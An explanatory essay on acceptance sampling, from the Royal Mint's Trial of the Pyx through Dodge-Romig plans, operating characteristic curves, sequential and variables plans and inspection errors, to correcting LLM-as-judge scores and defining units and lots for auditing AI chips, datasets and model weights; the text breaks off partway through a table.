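# Acceptance sampling for AI: from the Trial of the Pyx to auditing chips, datasets and models

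## The Trial of the Pyx and the terms of sampling inspection

In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from a batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. Industry has had a mathematical theory of the method since the 1920s. People now face the same problem of judging a whole from a part when they assess thousands of AI chips, a training dataset with billions of records, or a model with more possible outputs than anyone could read in a lifetime.

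Sampling inspection is far older than its theory. Its longest-running example is the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury in London tests a sample of the coins struck by the Royal Mint. The pyx is the chest that holds the sample until the trial. The word comes from the Latin *pyxis*, a small box, according to *The Trial of the Pyx*, an account by the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild whose members form the jury.

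Writers date the trial's origin differently because they are dating different things. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, dates the practice to as early as 1150. Grice (2016), in *Trial of the Pyx*, has regular examination of the coinage starting under Henry II, who came to the throne in 1154, after some kind of testing in Saxon times. In a writ of 1248, Henry III told the mayor and citizens of London to choose twelve citizens and twelve goldsmiths to examine the country's money on oath. The Goldsmiths' Company counts this as the first record of a public trial. A writ of Edward I from 1282 is the oldest surviving order for a trial, according to Encyclopedia of Money's *Trial of the Pyx (England)* (2015), and the Royal Mint Museum accordingly dates independent checks to "at least 1282". The passage that Grice quotes from the 1248 writ calls for a general review of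 the money, old and new, and doesn't mention coins kept back in a box, which is perhaps why the 1282 writ also has a claim to be the first.

### Why the inspectors sampled

Medieval London's mint was an independent business. It struck coins from gold that the king, barons and merchants brought in, and they all had reason to wonder whether the coins they got back held as much gold as they should. According to Stigler, they could not check every coin because there were too many to weigh one by one, and because testing a coin's fineness (its proportion of precious metal) destroyed it.

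The trial already had all the parts of a modern inspection scheme, so the modern terms fit it well. The *unit* is the single item tested and judged, here one coin. The *lot* is the batch of units accepted or rejected together, for instance a year's output of one type of coin. The *sample* is the set of units drawn from the lot for testing. The Mint is the *producer*, whose output is on trial, and the jury is the *inspector*, which judges that output.

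The trial also uses two kinds of standard. One is a target weight and fineness. The other is the *tolerance*, the permitted departure from the target, which the Mint's contracts called the *remedy* because the Master of the Mint had to remedy anything outside it. Medieval equipment could not strike identical coins, so some tolerance was unavoidable, and it had to limit both light and heavy coins. Light coins cheated the people who had supplied the gold, and merchants, as Stigler explains, would pick heavy coins out of circulation, melt them and have the metal struck again at a profit. A coin outside the tolerance is a *defective unit*, whether or not the error does any harm. For example, a coin a third of a grain too light is defective even though it buys as much bread as any other.

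The people at the early trials evidently knew that a sample is only useful if it resembles the lot. In a description from 1280 that Stigler quotes, the Master and an official called the Changer mix the coins by hand on a table until they are "well turned over and thoroughly mixed". The Changer then takes coins from the middle of the heap, moving round it nine or ten times, until he has six pounds. Stigler argues that parties so suspicious of one another would never have accepted a draw that did not look random to them. He infers this from their interests, because the earliest documents are not specific about the method, but it is hard to see what else the mixing was for.

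### How a trial runs

Section 8 of the Coinage Act 1971 is the legal basis for the present trial. A trial must take place at least once in every year in which the Mint issues coins, before a jury of at least six. *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998* (1998), as amended by later Orders, sets out the detailed procedure.

The Mint's chief executive, the Deputy Master, must first have staff pick coins at random from those ready for issue and set them aside. The producer thus draws the sample on which the inspector will judge it. Staff seal the coins in packets, 50 to a packet according to The Royal Mint's *The Trial of the Pyx*, and keep the packets in the pyx chests until the trial.

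The King's Remembrancer, a senior judge, presides at the trial and swears in the jury. The jurors first count the coins in each packet and compare the number with the Mint's own figure. The count would show if someone had removed a coin after the packet was sealed, but not if someone had swapped a coin for a better one. In Grice's description, each juror has a copper bowl and a wooden bowl, and opens a packet, puts one coin in the copper bowl for assay, and puts the rest in the wooden bowl for weighing. Machines count the small change.

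An assay is a test of what the metal consists of. The assayer compares the coins with a *trial plate*, a piece of metal that serves as the official reference for composition. The plates, and the standard weights, are in the keeping of a government measurement office, so neither the Mint nor the jury controls the reference. For gold coins the Order prescribes the following steps:

1. The jurors take as many coins as they think necessary from each packet and weigh them together.
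2. They melt those coins into an ingot for each type of coin and assay each ingot against the trial plate.
3. They weigh together all the coins still in the packets.
4. They take some further coins from that remainder, and weigh and assay each one separately.

For the cheaper metals, the jurors weigh coins in piles of just under a kilogram and assay at least 500 grams of coin. They also measure the diameters of between ten and twenty coins of each denomination. If the sample is very small, they test everything in the packets. Most of these findings concern totals and averages. The coins must be "on the whole" within the permitted variation, so a pile can pass with some defective coins in it. For most of the small change, nobody classifies individual coins as good or defective.

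Every juror signs the written verdict, which must give the size of any variation from the standard. The Treasury publishes it in the *London Gazette*, the official journal. For example, *Trial of the Pyx 2014* (2014) reports that of three gold sovereigns the jurors weighed individually, one was one milligram below the standard weight, one was two milligrams below and one was four milligrams above. The ingot made from most of the ordinary gold coins was 1.2 parts per thousand finer than standard, which was within tolerance.

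The same verdict also covers six gold and six silver coins of a kilogram each. All twelve were light, the gold ones by between 1.49 and 8.01 grams and the silver ones by between 6.22 and 8.77, but they passed because each was within its tolerance. If each coin were equally likely to be heavy or light, independently of the others, all twelve would be light about once in 4,000 trials. Something common to the coins presumably made them light, and a test that checks each coin separately cannot detect it.

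### How many coins, and the verdict of 2026

The 1998 Order sets the sample size as a share of output, and the share varies by metal. *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2016* (2016) made most of these shares much smaller.

| Coins | 1998 Order | After the 2016 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Silver Maundy money (ceremonial coins) | 1 in 150 | 1 in 150 |
| Other silver | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
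| Gold-plated silver | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Cupro-nickel above ten pence | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cupro-nickel of ten pence or less | 1 in 20,000 (1 in 5,000 in years of low output) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Nickel-brass | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Bimetallic | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Platinum coins joined the list in 2005, at 1 in 150. Whatever the share works out at, the Mint must set apart at least ten coins of each denomination. That minimum matters more than it used to. Under the original ratio it decided the sample for any issue of fewer than 20,000 gold coins, and since 2016 it has done so for any issue of fewer than 100,000. (Taking a fixed percentage of every lot is a questionable way to choose a sample size, for reasons that belong to the theory of acceptance plans.)

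On 7 May 2026 the King's Remembrancer gave a positive verdict on 7,838 coins, sampled from those the Mint struck in 2025. According to The Goldsmiths' Company's *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House* (2026), the Mint handed the coins over in February and the London Assay Office tested them for three months. The sample was much smaller than the 50,000 or more coins that the Company's general account gives as normal, probably in part because of the lower sampling ratios.

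The verdict came long after many of the coins had left the Mint. The Order's definition of coins "ready for issue" includes coins that the Mint has already sent to banks, so the modern trial is in effect an audit after the fact, and the jury cannot stop a bad lot from going out. The Act refers only to the proceedings "(if any)" that might follow a verdict.

### What the Master owed

In earlier centuries the result had greater consequences. Isaac Newton, who was Master of the Mint in the early eighteenth century, described the system in a memorandum that survives in several drafts, which The Newton Project has transcribed as *A Memorial concerning the Trial of the Monies in ye Pix*. The Mint took two coins from every "journey", or batch of new coins. The King's assayer tested one of them inside the Mint before the batch left. If it failed, the Master had to recoin the money at his own expense.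 This was acceptance sampling in the full sense, because the lot was accepted or rejected before anybody received it. The other coin went into the pyx for the later, more solemn trial.

At that trial, in Newton's account, the jury had no verdict of guilt to reach. It was "a Jury of enquiry not of judgment" (in modern spelling), whose members weighed and assayed the coins and reported the bare facts, so that the King and the Master could settle their account. The settlement had three outcomes:

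- If the coins were worse than standard but within the remedy, officials recorded the shortfall and the Master became "proportionally" a debtor to the King.
- If the coins were better than standard, the King reduced the Master's debt.
- If they were outside the remedy, the Master paid a fine and ransom at the King's will.

Newton insisted that the trial take place in front of the Mint's officers as well as the jury, partly to guard against inspectors who could not be trusted. He argued in the memorandum that a private trial would not bind the Master, because the contract with the King did not provide for one, and that it would leave the Mint at the mercy of the Goldsmiths' interests.

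History Hit's *The Royal Mint* lists fines, removal from office and imprisonment among the historical penalties for coins that fell outside the remedy. None of these penalties applies now. The Chancellor of the Exchequer is Master of the Mint today and is only formally responsible for the result.

### One coin's tolerance and a hundred coins' tolerance

The jurors weighed coins together, perhaps a hundred at a time. Stigler considers this good experimental practice, because one weighing introduces only one error from the scales, while a hundred separate weighings would introduce a hundred. But the Exchequer set the tolerance for the whole pile by multiplying the tolerance for one coin by the number of coins, which Stigler identifies as the trial's great mistake. The chance variation of a total grows only with the square root of the number of coins. Nobody knew this until Abraham de Moivre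 worked it out for a special case around 1730.

The rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a mint's coins have a certain average weight, and write X₁, X₂, ..., Xₙ for the amounts by which n coins differ from that average. The usual measure of how much such amounts vary is the variance, the average of their squares; its square root is the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The variance of the total error of n coins is

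The variance of the sum X₁ + X₂ + ... + Xₙ is the sum of the n variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs.

A covariance measures how much two errors tend to vary together. If the coins' errors are independent, so that one coin's error doesn't help predict another's, every covariance is zero and the variance of the total is just the sum of the separate variances, nσ². The standard deviation of the total is therefore **σ√n**, and that of the average is σ/√n. Because heavy and light coins partly cancel, the typical error in the total shrinks relative to the total weight as the number of coins grows.

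This result depends on the coins' errors being independent. If one faulty setting instead makes every coin in the pile err by the same amount, the errors do not cancel. Each covariance equals σ², so the total has variance n²σ² and standard deviation nσ. The Exchequer's multiplication is therefore correct for coins that all err together, but far too generous for coins that err independently.

### Ten thousand sovereigns

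Data from 1848 give the weights of 10,000 gold sovereigns, grouped into classes. A commission of inquiry into the Royal Mint published them, and they survive in HistData, a collection of historical data sets. The documentation, HistData's *Trial of the Pyx*, gives the remedy for one sovereign as 0.25625 grains, on a coin of about 123 grains. (A grain is about 65 milligrams.) Auerbach (2021), in a university lecture titled *The Trial of the Pyx*, calculates a standard deviation of about 0.13 grains, so the remedy was nearly two standard deviations. About one coin in twenty would exceed that limit by chance, and 454 of the 10,000 did.

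The two rules give very different tolerances once the coins go on the scales together:

| Coins weighed together | One coin's tolerance × n | One coin's tolerance × √n | Shortfall if every coin is 0.2 grains light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 grains | 0.26 grains | 0.2 grains |
| 100 | 26 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 8.2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 26 | 2,000 |

A mint that made every coin 0.2 grains too light would pass the old test however many coins were weighed. Under the root-n rule it would fail with a hundred coins, because the pile would be 20 grains short, about fifteen times the standard deviation of 1.3 grains for a pile from an honest mint. On a million sovereigns, the mint would keep back 200,000 grains of metal, the weight of about 1,600 coins.

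Such a mint would also have to make coins of very consistent weight. If it aimed 0.2 grains low and its coins varied as they did in 1848, about a third of them would be more than 0.26 grains light, and a jury that weighed some coins separately would soon notice. The modern procedure for gold uses both bulk weighing with a tight tolerance, which detects a small shift shared by all the coins, and individual weighing, which detects erratic coins whose errors can cancel out when coins are weighed together.

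The 1848 figures also list the coins by bag, which makes it possible to check whether their weights varied independently. In bag 7, 633 of the 1,000 coins were below the standard weight, compared with 357 in bag 8. If all the coins had varied independently around one average, each bag would have had about 486 light coins, with a standard deviation of about 16, so these two bags are some nine and eight standard deviations away. According to HistData, the bags were chosen as examples near, below and above the standard, with bag 7 from the light group and bag 8 from the heavy one. That selection cannot explain a gap this large, because even among thousands of independent bags one would hardly expect any to be more than four or five standard deviations out. Coins from the same bag were alike in weight, presumably because they shared a setting of the machinery or a bar of metal.

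Errors shared by coins from the same bag change the fair tolerance. If we assume a typical weight for each class of coins, the bag averages have a standard deviation of about 0.02 grains, compared with the 0.004 expected if the errors were independent. For 100 coins from one bag, the independent errors contribute 1.3 grains and the shared error about 2 (100 × 0.02). Combined, they give a standard deviation of about 2.4 grains, because their squares add. A tolerance of two standard deviations is then 4.8 grains, compared with 2.6 under the root-n rule. For 1,000 coins from one bag, it is about 41 grains, compared with 8.2. These estimates are probably too high because the bags were chosen deliberately. They are still much closer to the root-n rule than to the old multiplication, and the mint with its 20-grain shortfall still fails. But the shared error grows in proportion to the number of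 coins, so weighing more coins from the same bag does not reduce it relative to their total weight.

The strict rule also has a practical difficulty. The 10,000 sovereigns were on average about 0.01 grains too heavy, less than one part in ten thousand. Their total excess was roughly 100 grains, while the root-n tolerance for a pile of that size is 26 grains, so a good nineteenth-century mint would have failed for an error too small to matter. The root-n rule accounts only for chance variation in the total. A sensible tolerance for a large pile must also allow for some steady error, and how much the Crown should accept has to be decided separately.

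### Whether anyone took advantage

The old rule left room for cheating, but Stigler reports only "a limited amount of evidence" that Masters gradually exploited it as they learned how light they could safely make their coins. He adds that the English testified that the French did this, and he suspects that the French said the same of the English, but accusations between rival mints are poor evidence of what either did.

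Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes another way to profit. Because the tolerance was so wide, a mint could let its coins vary widely in weight, and someone inside could pick out the heavy ones, melt them, and strike them again at the proper weight. Wainer presents this as an opportunity and doesn't name anyone who took it.

Auerbach thinks the Mint probably did not take advantage, because there is no evidence that it knew the root-n rule and because the trial served mainly to give the public confidence in the currency. The first reason is weak, since a Master could have learned over a few trials, without knowing the rule, that slightly light coins always passed.

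According to Newton's memorandum, *Query regarding the master's liability for pyx trial results*, the Master owed the King any difference that fell within the remedy, the permitted tolerance. Newton also recalls an older arrangement for silver that worked in both directions. If a pound of coin contained more than 62 shillings, meaning that the coins were light, the Master paid the surplus to the Crown, and the Crown made good any deficit. Under rules like these, a loose tolerance protected the Master from punishment, but he was supposed to return the gain from light coins to the Crown. How much of it he returned would depend on how officials scaled the shortfall in the box up to the whole coinage. The rules of Newton's day are also weak evidence for the terms of the thirteenth century.

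Newton and the Mint's *Result of pyx trial held 29 August 1716* covers a trial from Newton's time as Master. It sets the remedy for gold at 40 grains on the pound and scales it in proportion to the whole box, which comes to a little over four ounces, worth £15 19s. 6d. Half of this, £7 19s. 9d., applied to the number of coins, and the box held £6 11s. 3d. "too much in tale", that is, too many coins for their weight. The coins passed, although they were about 0.3 per cent light and the shortfall used up more than four-fifths of that half.

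The coins would have failed a root-n test by a wide margin. The size of the remedy implies that the box held nearly 52 pounds of gold. If half the remedy, 20 grains, was a fair allowance for one pound of coin, and each pound varied independently, the allowance for the box would have been about 144 grains. The shortfall was about 850 grains, too large to be due to chance. The cause could have been a deliberate policy of striking close to the lower limit, or an honest workman's reference weight that was slightly too small. The account with the King came out the same in either case.

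## Acceptance plans and their two risks

The Exchequer set its tolerance for a pile of coins without knowing how often a good mint would fail the test or a bad one pass it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, worked out those two chances for factory goods in the 1920s. Harold Dodge wondered how many items in a lot an inspector needed to examine, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on the history of quality control, and Harry Romig joined him in finding out. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described a way to give the buyer definite protection against bad lots at the least expense. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provided tables from which an inspector could read off the number of items to test.

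The Second World War made the method standard practice. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency's handbook, uses bullets as an example. Testing every bullet would leave the army none to ship, but if it tested none, some might fail in battle. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for the Army Ordnance Department in 1942. Their successor, Military Standard 105, went through four revisions before the army stopped supporting it in 1995. The civilian standards derived from it, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 elsewhere, are still in use.

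### A plan and its curve

An *acceptance plan* consists of a sample size, n, and an *acceptance number*, c. The inspector draws n units at random from a lot of N, tests them, and accepts the lot if c or fewer are defective. Dodge and Romig called for inspecting every remaining unit in a rejected lot and replacing the defective ones. Some buyers return the lot instead.

The *producer's risk* is the probability that a plan rejects a lot at a stated good quality level, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that it accepts a lot at a stated bad level. The good level is usually the *acceptable quality limit* (AQL), the largest share of defective units that the two sides have agreed to treat as satisfactory. The bad level is the *rejectable quality level*, which Dodge and Romig called the lot tolerance. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter, gives the customary values as 5%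 for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's.

The AQL mainly protects the producer and is not a promise to the buyer. In the American standard, the ordinary plan for a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 units with an AQL of 1.5% is to test 125 units and accept the lot if no more than five are defective. A lot with 1.5% defective passes about 99% of the time, but a lot with 7% defective, more than four times the AQL, still passes about 12% of the time. To know what they are protected against, buyers have to look at the rejectable level or, better, the whole curve.

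That curve, called the *operating characteristic curve*, shows how the probability that a plan accepts a lot depends on the lot's share of defective units. Bell's engineers called it the probability of acceptance curve. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* credits the present name to a Colonel Zornig at the army's Ballistic Research Laboratories just before the war. A perfect plan's curve would stay at 100% up to the agreed limit and then drop straight to zero. Only a faultless test of every unit can achieve this. The curve of any real plan slopes, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

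Two formulas give the curve. If the lot contains exactly D defective units, the chance of acceptance is *hypergeometric*:

**P(accept) = sum over d = 0 to c of C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)**

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n units out of N. The formula counts the samples with d defective units, for each d that the plan allows, and divides by the number of all possible samples. If instead each unit has the same probability p of being defective, independently of the others, the chance is *binomial*:

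**P(accept) = sum over d = 0 to c of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)**

The hypergeometric formula applies to one particular lot, whose quality is the fraction D/N of its units that are defective. The binomial formula applies to a source of lots, whose quality is the *process average*, the long-run share of defective units it produces. A process with an average of 1% will produce some lots of 100 with no defective units and others with three or four. Dodge and Romig used both formulas in the same tables. They calculated the consumer's risk for a finite lot, because the consumer receives that lot, and the producer's risk for the general output, because the producer is subject to the plan over many lots. When the sample is less than about a tenth of the lot, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

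### Allowing no defective units

The simplest plan has c = 0, so that one defective unit condemns the lot. The binomial formula then shrinks to (1 − p)^n, the chance that n units in a row are good. To keep the consumer's risk at β or below for a lot with a share p defective, the inspector needs (1 − p)^n ≤ β. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

**n = ln β / ln(1 − p), rounded up**

For a 5% risk of accepting a lot that is 1% defective, n is 2.996 / 0.01005, which rounds up to 299. For a lot that is 0.1% defective, n is 2,995. Making the standard ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests, and none of them may find a defect.

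In a small lot the inspector can stop somewhat earlier, because each good unit tested raises the share of defective units among those left. By the hypergeometric formula, ruling out a 1% defect rate at 5% risk takes 258 tests for a lot of 1,000 with ten defective units. For a lot of 100 with one defective unit, it takes 95 tests, which is nearly the whole lot.

The plan is hard on producers. Suppose a lot has only 0.1% defective, ten times better than the level the buyer wants to exclude. The chance of 299 clean tests is 0.999^299, or about 74%, so the inspector rejects 26% of such lots. The remedy is to allow a few defective units and test more:

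| Defective units allowed | Tests needed to hold the risk at 5% for lots with 1% defective | Lots with 0.1% defective that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

Dodge and Romig worked through a similar case, with lots of 1,000 units from a process that averages 0.45% defective. A lot that is 3% defective should pass no more than 10% of the time. A zero-failure plan needs only 75 tests but has a producer's risk of 28.7%. Testing 170 units and allowing up to two defective ones lowers that risk to 4.2%. It also reduces the average number of inspections per lot from 340 to 205, because someone must inspect every unit of a rejected lot and this plan rejects fewer lots.

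There are still good reasons to allow no defective units in the sample. A buyer may be unwilling to accept a lot after seeing a defective unit in it, and a single failure may be serious enough to stop everything while somebody finds the cause. *Statistical Quality Control* describes a worse reason, the "illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect."

### What a clean sample excludes

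Running the same calculation backwards gives the defect rates that a clean sample rules out. If n tests find no defects, the largest share of defective units that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n. This is the *rule of three*: **no failures in n tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.** With 299 clean tests, the rule gives 1.003% and the exact answer is 0.997%. Even with ten tests, the rule is fairly close, at 30% compared with 26%.

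The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that an accepted lot is good. If a supplier's lots all have exactly 1% defective, the 299-test plan still accepts about one in twenty of them. Each accepted lot gets a certificate that reads "below 1% with 95% confidence", and all of these certificates are wrong. How many accepted lots are bad depends on how many bad lots come in, which the sample size does not determine. Dodge and Romig used the count of defective units only to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality, and they claimed good results for the rule over many repetitions.

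### Why a fixed percentage misleads

Before these calculations became common, factories often tested a fixed share of each lot, say 10%, and allowed no defective units. It seems fair, but it treats lots of different sizes very differently. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the results for lots with 4% defective:

| Lot size | 10% sample | Lots with 4% defective that pass | Share defective at which half of lots pass |
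|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 81% | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% | 6% |
| 200 | 20 | 42% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.35% | 0.65% |

In the first row, a lot of 50 has two defective units and passes if both are among the 45 that nobody tests. The chance of that is 45/50 × 44/49, or 81%. A lot of 1,000 passes only if all forty defective units go untested, which is much less likely. Mediocre goods are therefore more likely to be accepted if the producer submits them in small lots.

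A plan's risks depend much more on the number of units tested than on the size of the lot. If a plan tests 20 units and accepts the lot only when none is defective, it passes a lot of 1,000 with 5% defective 35.5% of the time, and an infinitely large lot with the same share defective 35.8% of the time. A sample of 20 is about as informative for a million units as for a thousand, because the chance that the next random unit is defective depends on the share of defective units, not on how many units there are.

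Lot size still matters because a wrong decision about a large lot costs more. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) calls it unacceptable to fix the two risks without regard to lot size and costs, and would do so only as a last resort. In his model of a producer who inspects finished lots against a chosen lot tolerance, the best sample is a smaller percentage of a larger lot. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the lot size if the process average is constant. If the average drifts from lot to lot, it grows with the two-thirds power, so a lot a thousand times larger needs a sample a hundred times larger.

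The Trial of the Pyx uses fixed percentages. Suppose the jury only counted coins outside the tolerance and allowed none, and that 1% of an issue of gold coins were outside it. The ratios in *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998* and *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2016* would then give these chances of passing:

| Gold coins issued | Sample at 1 in 2,000 (1998) | Chance of passing | Sample at 1 in 10,000 (2016) | Chance of passing |
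|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 (the minimum) | 90% | 10 (the minimum) | 90% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 61% | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.7% | 100 | 37% |

An issue must now contain about three million coins for its sample to reach the 300 good coins needed to rule out a 1% defect rate. For gold and silver coins of a kilogram or more, *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2012* (2012) lowered the minimum sample to three. Even if a fifth of a large issue were defective, all three coins would be good about half the time. The Order also requires the jury to weigh each of these coins separately, so for these coins the trial does judge each one individually.

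For most other coins it does not. The table makes the trial look weaker than it is, because the jury measures weight, composition and sometimes diameter, and a measurement gives more information than a pass-or-fail result.

### Measuring instead of counting

Weighing coins together can distinguish a good mint from a light one better than judging each coin as pass or fail, as the sovereigns of 1848 show. Their weights had a standard deviation of about 0.13 grains, and about 5% of them fell outside the remedy. If the mint had aimed 0.1 grains low, that share would have risen to about 12%. A test that judges ten coins one by one and allows no defects would pass the good mint 60% of the time and the light one 28%. If the ten coins are instead weighed together, and the mint fails when their average is more than 0.07 grains below standard, the good mint passes 95% of the time and the light one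 about 22%, provided the coins' errors are independent.

A *variables plan* applies this idea to a limit that individual units must meet. *Variables Sampling Plans*, from the same textbook as the chapter on counting plans, works out a plan that accepts lots with 1% defective 95% of the time and lots with 4.6% defective 10% of the time. The inspector:

1. measures 21 units drawn at random;
2. takes the average and subtracts the lower limit that units must meet;
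3. divides the result by the standard deviation of the process, σ;
4. accepts the lot if the answer is more than 1.967.

In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 1% of units fall below the limit when the average is 2.33σ above it, and 4.6% do when the average is 1.69σ above it. The cut-off lies between these two distances. A counting plan with nearly the same risks needs about 144 units and allows three defective ones.

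The saving of more than 120 tests depends on the measurements following a normal distribution and the inspector knowing σ. The 21 units may well include no defective ones, and the inspector infers the share of defective units from the assumed shape of the tail. This can miss a small group of units with a separate fault, whose measurements lie far from the rest but barely move the average. A counting plan needs more tests but doesn't assume any particular shape for the tail, though it can only find defects that turn up in the sample.

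### Sampling in stages

An inspector can also save tests by stopping early when the answer is clear. In a *double plan*, the first sample is enough to accept very good lots and reject very bad ones, and only doubtful lots need a second. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000. Under the single plan, the inspector tests 134 units and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. Under the double plan, the inspector tests 88 units, accepts the lot if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most four. Both plans accept about 8% of lots with 5% defective. The double plan accepts slightly more of the lots with 1% defective, and needs about 106 tests on average for those lots.

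Dodge and Romig found that double sampling usually reduced inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 50%, but that interruptions and extra handling often made single sampling cheaper. They also noticed that people liked double sampling because it seemed to give the lot a second chance. Where each test takes days, as in food microbiology, waiting for the first sample's results may cost more than testing the second sample.

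In a *sequential plan*, the inspector decides after every unit whether to accept the lot, reject it or keep sampling. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the usual rule during the Second World War. After each unit, the inspector calculates a ratio by dividing the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad by their probability if it is good. Suppose a bad lot is 1% defective, a good lot is 0.1% defective, and both risks are set at 5%. A defective unit multiplies the ratio by 10 because it is ten times likelier in the bad lot. A good unit multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, which reduces it by slightly less than 1%. The inspector accepts the lot when the ratio falls to 1/19 (0.05/0.95) and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

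The inspector accepts the lot after 326 tests if none of the units is defective. One defective unit delays acceptance by about 255 tests, and if a second appears within the first 185 tests, the inspector rejects the lot. On average the plan needs roughly 400 tests for a good lot and 250 for a bad one, compared with 628 for the fixed plan that has similar risks. (An inspector using the fixed plan could also stop at the third defective unit, which in a bad lot would come after about 300 tests.) ISO (2006), the international standards body, recommends sequential plans for goods of very high quality, because they have the smallest average sample of any plan with similar statistical properties. But no plan can accept a lot here after fewer than 299 clean tests. If it did, more than 5% of lots with 1% defective units would pass on those clean results alone.

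BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of a later standard, states that the method assumes defects occur at random and independently, either in a process under statistical control or in a large isolated lot with well under 10% defective. Independence matters a great deal in this example because two defective units close together can be enough to reject a lot. If faults come in clusters, the second defect may add little information.

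Inspectors use all these plans to judge one lot at a time. Under the military standards and their successors, they also make inspection stricter or lighter depending on the supplier's record. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that inspecting samples from each lot is the wrong approach when the process is stable.

### When the test makes mistakes

Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect. Real tests miss some defective units and raise false alarms about good ones. Let b be the share of defective units that the test misses, and a the share of good units that it wrongly flags. The share it will report as defective is then

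**p′ = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)**

Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, give this standard formula and put p′ into the binomial expression in place of p. (The substitution does not work for the hypergeometric one.) For the plan with 299 tests and no defective units allowed, the chances of acceptance become:

| Test | Lot with no defective units | Lot with 0.1% | Lot with 1% |
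|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 74% | 5% |
| Misses 20% of defective units | 100% | 79% | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of good units | 22% | 17% | 1% |
| Does both | 22% | 18% | 2% |

If the test misses a fifth of the defective units, the consumer's risk nearly doubles, and the inspector needs 373 tests to bring it back to 5%. A false-alarm rate of one in 200 is far more harmful, because nearly all the units are good and each one tested can trigger a false alarm. At that rate, a flawless lot fails 78% of the time. Maisano and colleagues describe the general effect of such errors as a flatter curve, with more bad lots accepted and more good ones rejected. These two effects don't always occur together. In the bottom row, false alarms make the zero-failure plan reject so many lots of every kind that fewer bad ones get through, though the plan is then useless to an honest producer.

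The way to reduce false alarms with the least work is to re-examine every flagged unit with a better test, since few units are flagged. This doesn't reduce missed defects, because nobody re-examines the units that passed. Maisano and colleagues study having several inspectors judge each unit. If a unit counts as good only when every inspector passes it, false alarms become more common. With three inspectors who each have the error rates in the bottom row, a flawless lot would pass about 1% of the time. A majority vote works much better, passing the flawless lot 98% of the time and the lot with 1% defective about 7% of the time. These figures assume that the inspectors make mistakes independently; if all three overlook the same kind of defect, voting doesn't help catch it.

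If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true share of defective units from the reported one: p = (p′ − a)/(1 − a − b). Developers of large language models (AI systems that generate text) now face the same kind of error whenever they use one model to grade another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge would give a score of 30% to a model whose answers were all wrong, and 84% to one that was right 90% of the time.

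In practice nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, so people estimate them from answers that humans have also graded. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build that uncertainty into the test. They calculate the failure rate the judge would report for a system exactly at the permitted limit, then lower that threshold to allow for chance in the large judge-graded sample and in both estimated error rates. In one comparison they used 100 human-graded answers and 10,000 graded by the judge. Every practical method they tried did worse than an ideal version with error rates known exactly, and adding the judge's grades improved on using the human grades alone only if the judge was accurate enough.

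When failures are rare, the main difficulty is estimating the judge's false-alarm rate precisely enough. Suppose the judge wrongly flags five of 1,000 answers that humans have checked and found good. The estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If the judge also misses a fifth of real failures, the estimated failure rate after correction has a standard error of about 0.28 points. That is too large to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, even if the judge grades a million answers.

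## What counts as a unit and a lot in AI

The formulas for acceptance plans apply to anything that an inspector can draw at random and judge good or defective. With coins the unit is obvious. In AI there are at least five candidates, and 299 clean tests would support a different claim for each. (A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output.)

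| Unit | Lot | The unit is defective if | Cost of one test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip | The chips in one production batch | it computes wrongly or departs from the approved design | Machine time, or the chip itself if the inspector must cut it open | Few chips in this batch are defective |
| A record in a dataset | One frozen version of the dataset | it breaks a stated rule, for instance by having a wrong label | Seconds or minutes of a person's reading time | Few records in this version break the rule |
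| A deployed copy of a model's weights | All the copies that run under one name | it differs from the released file | Almost nothing, for someone with access to the server | The servers hold the released weights |
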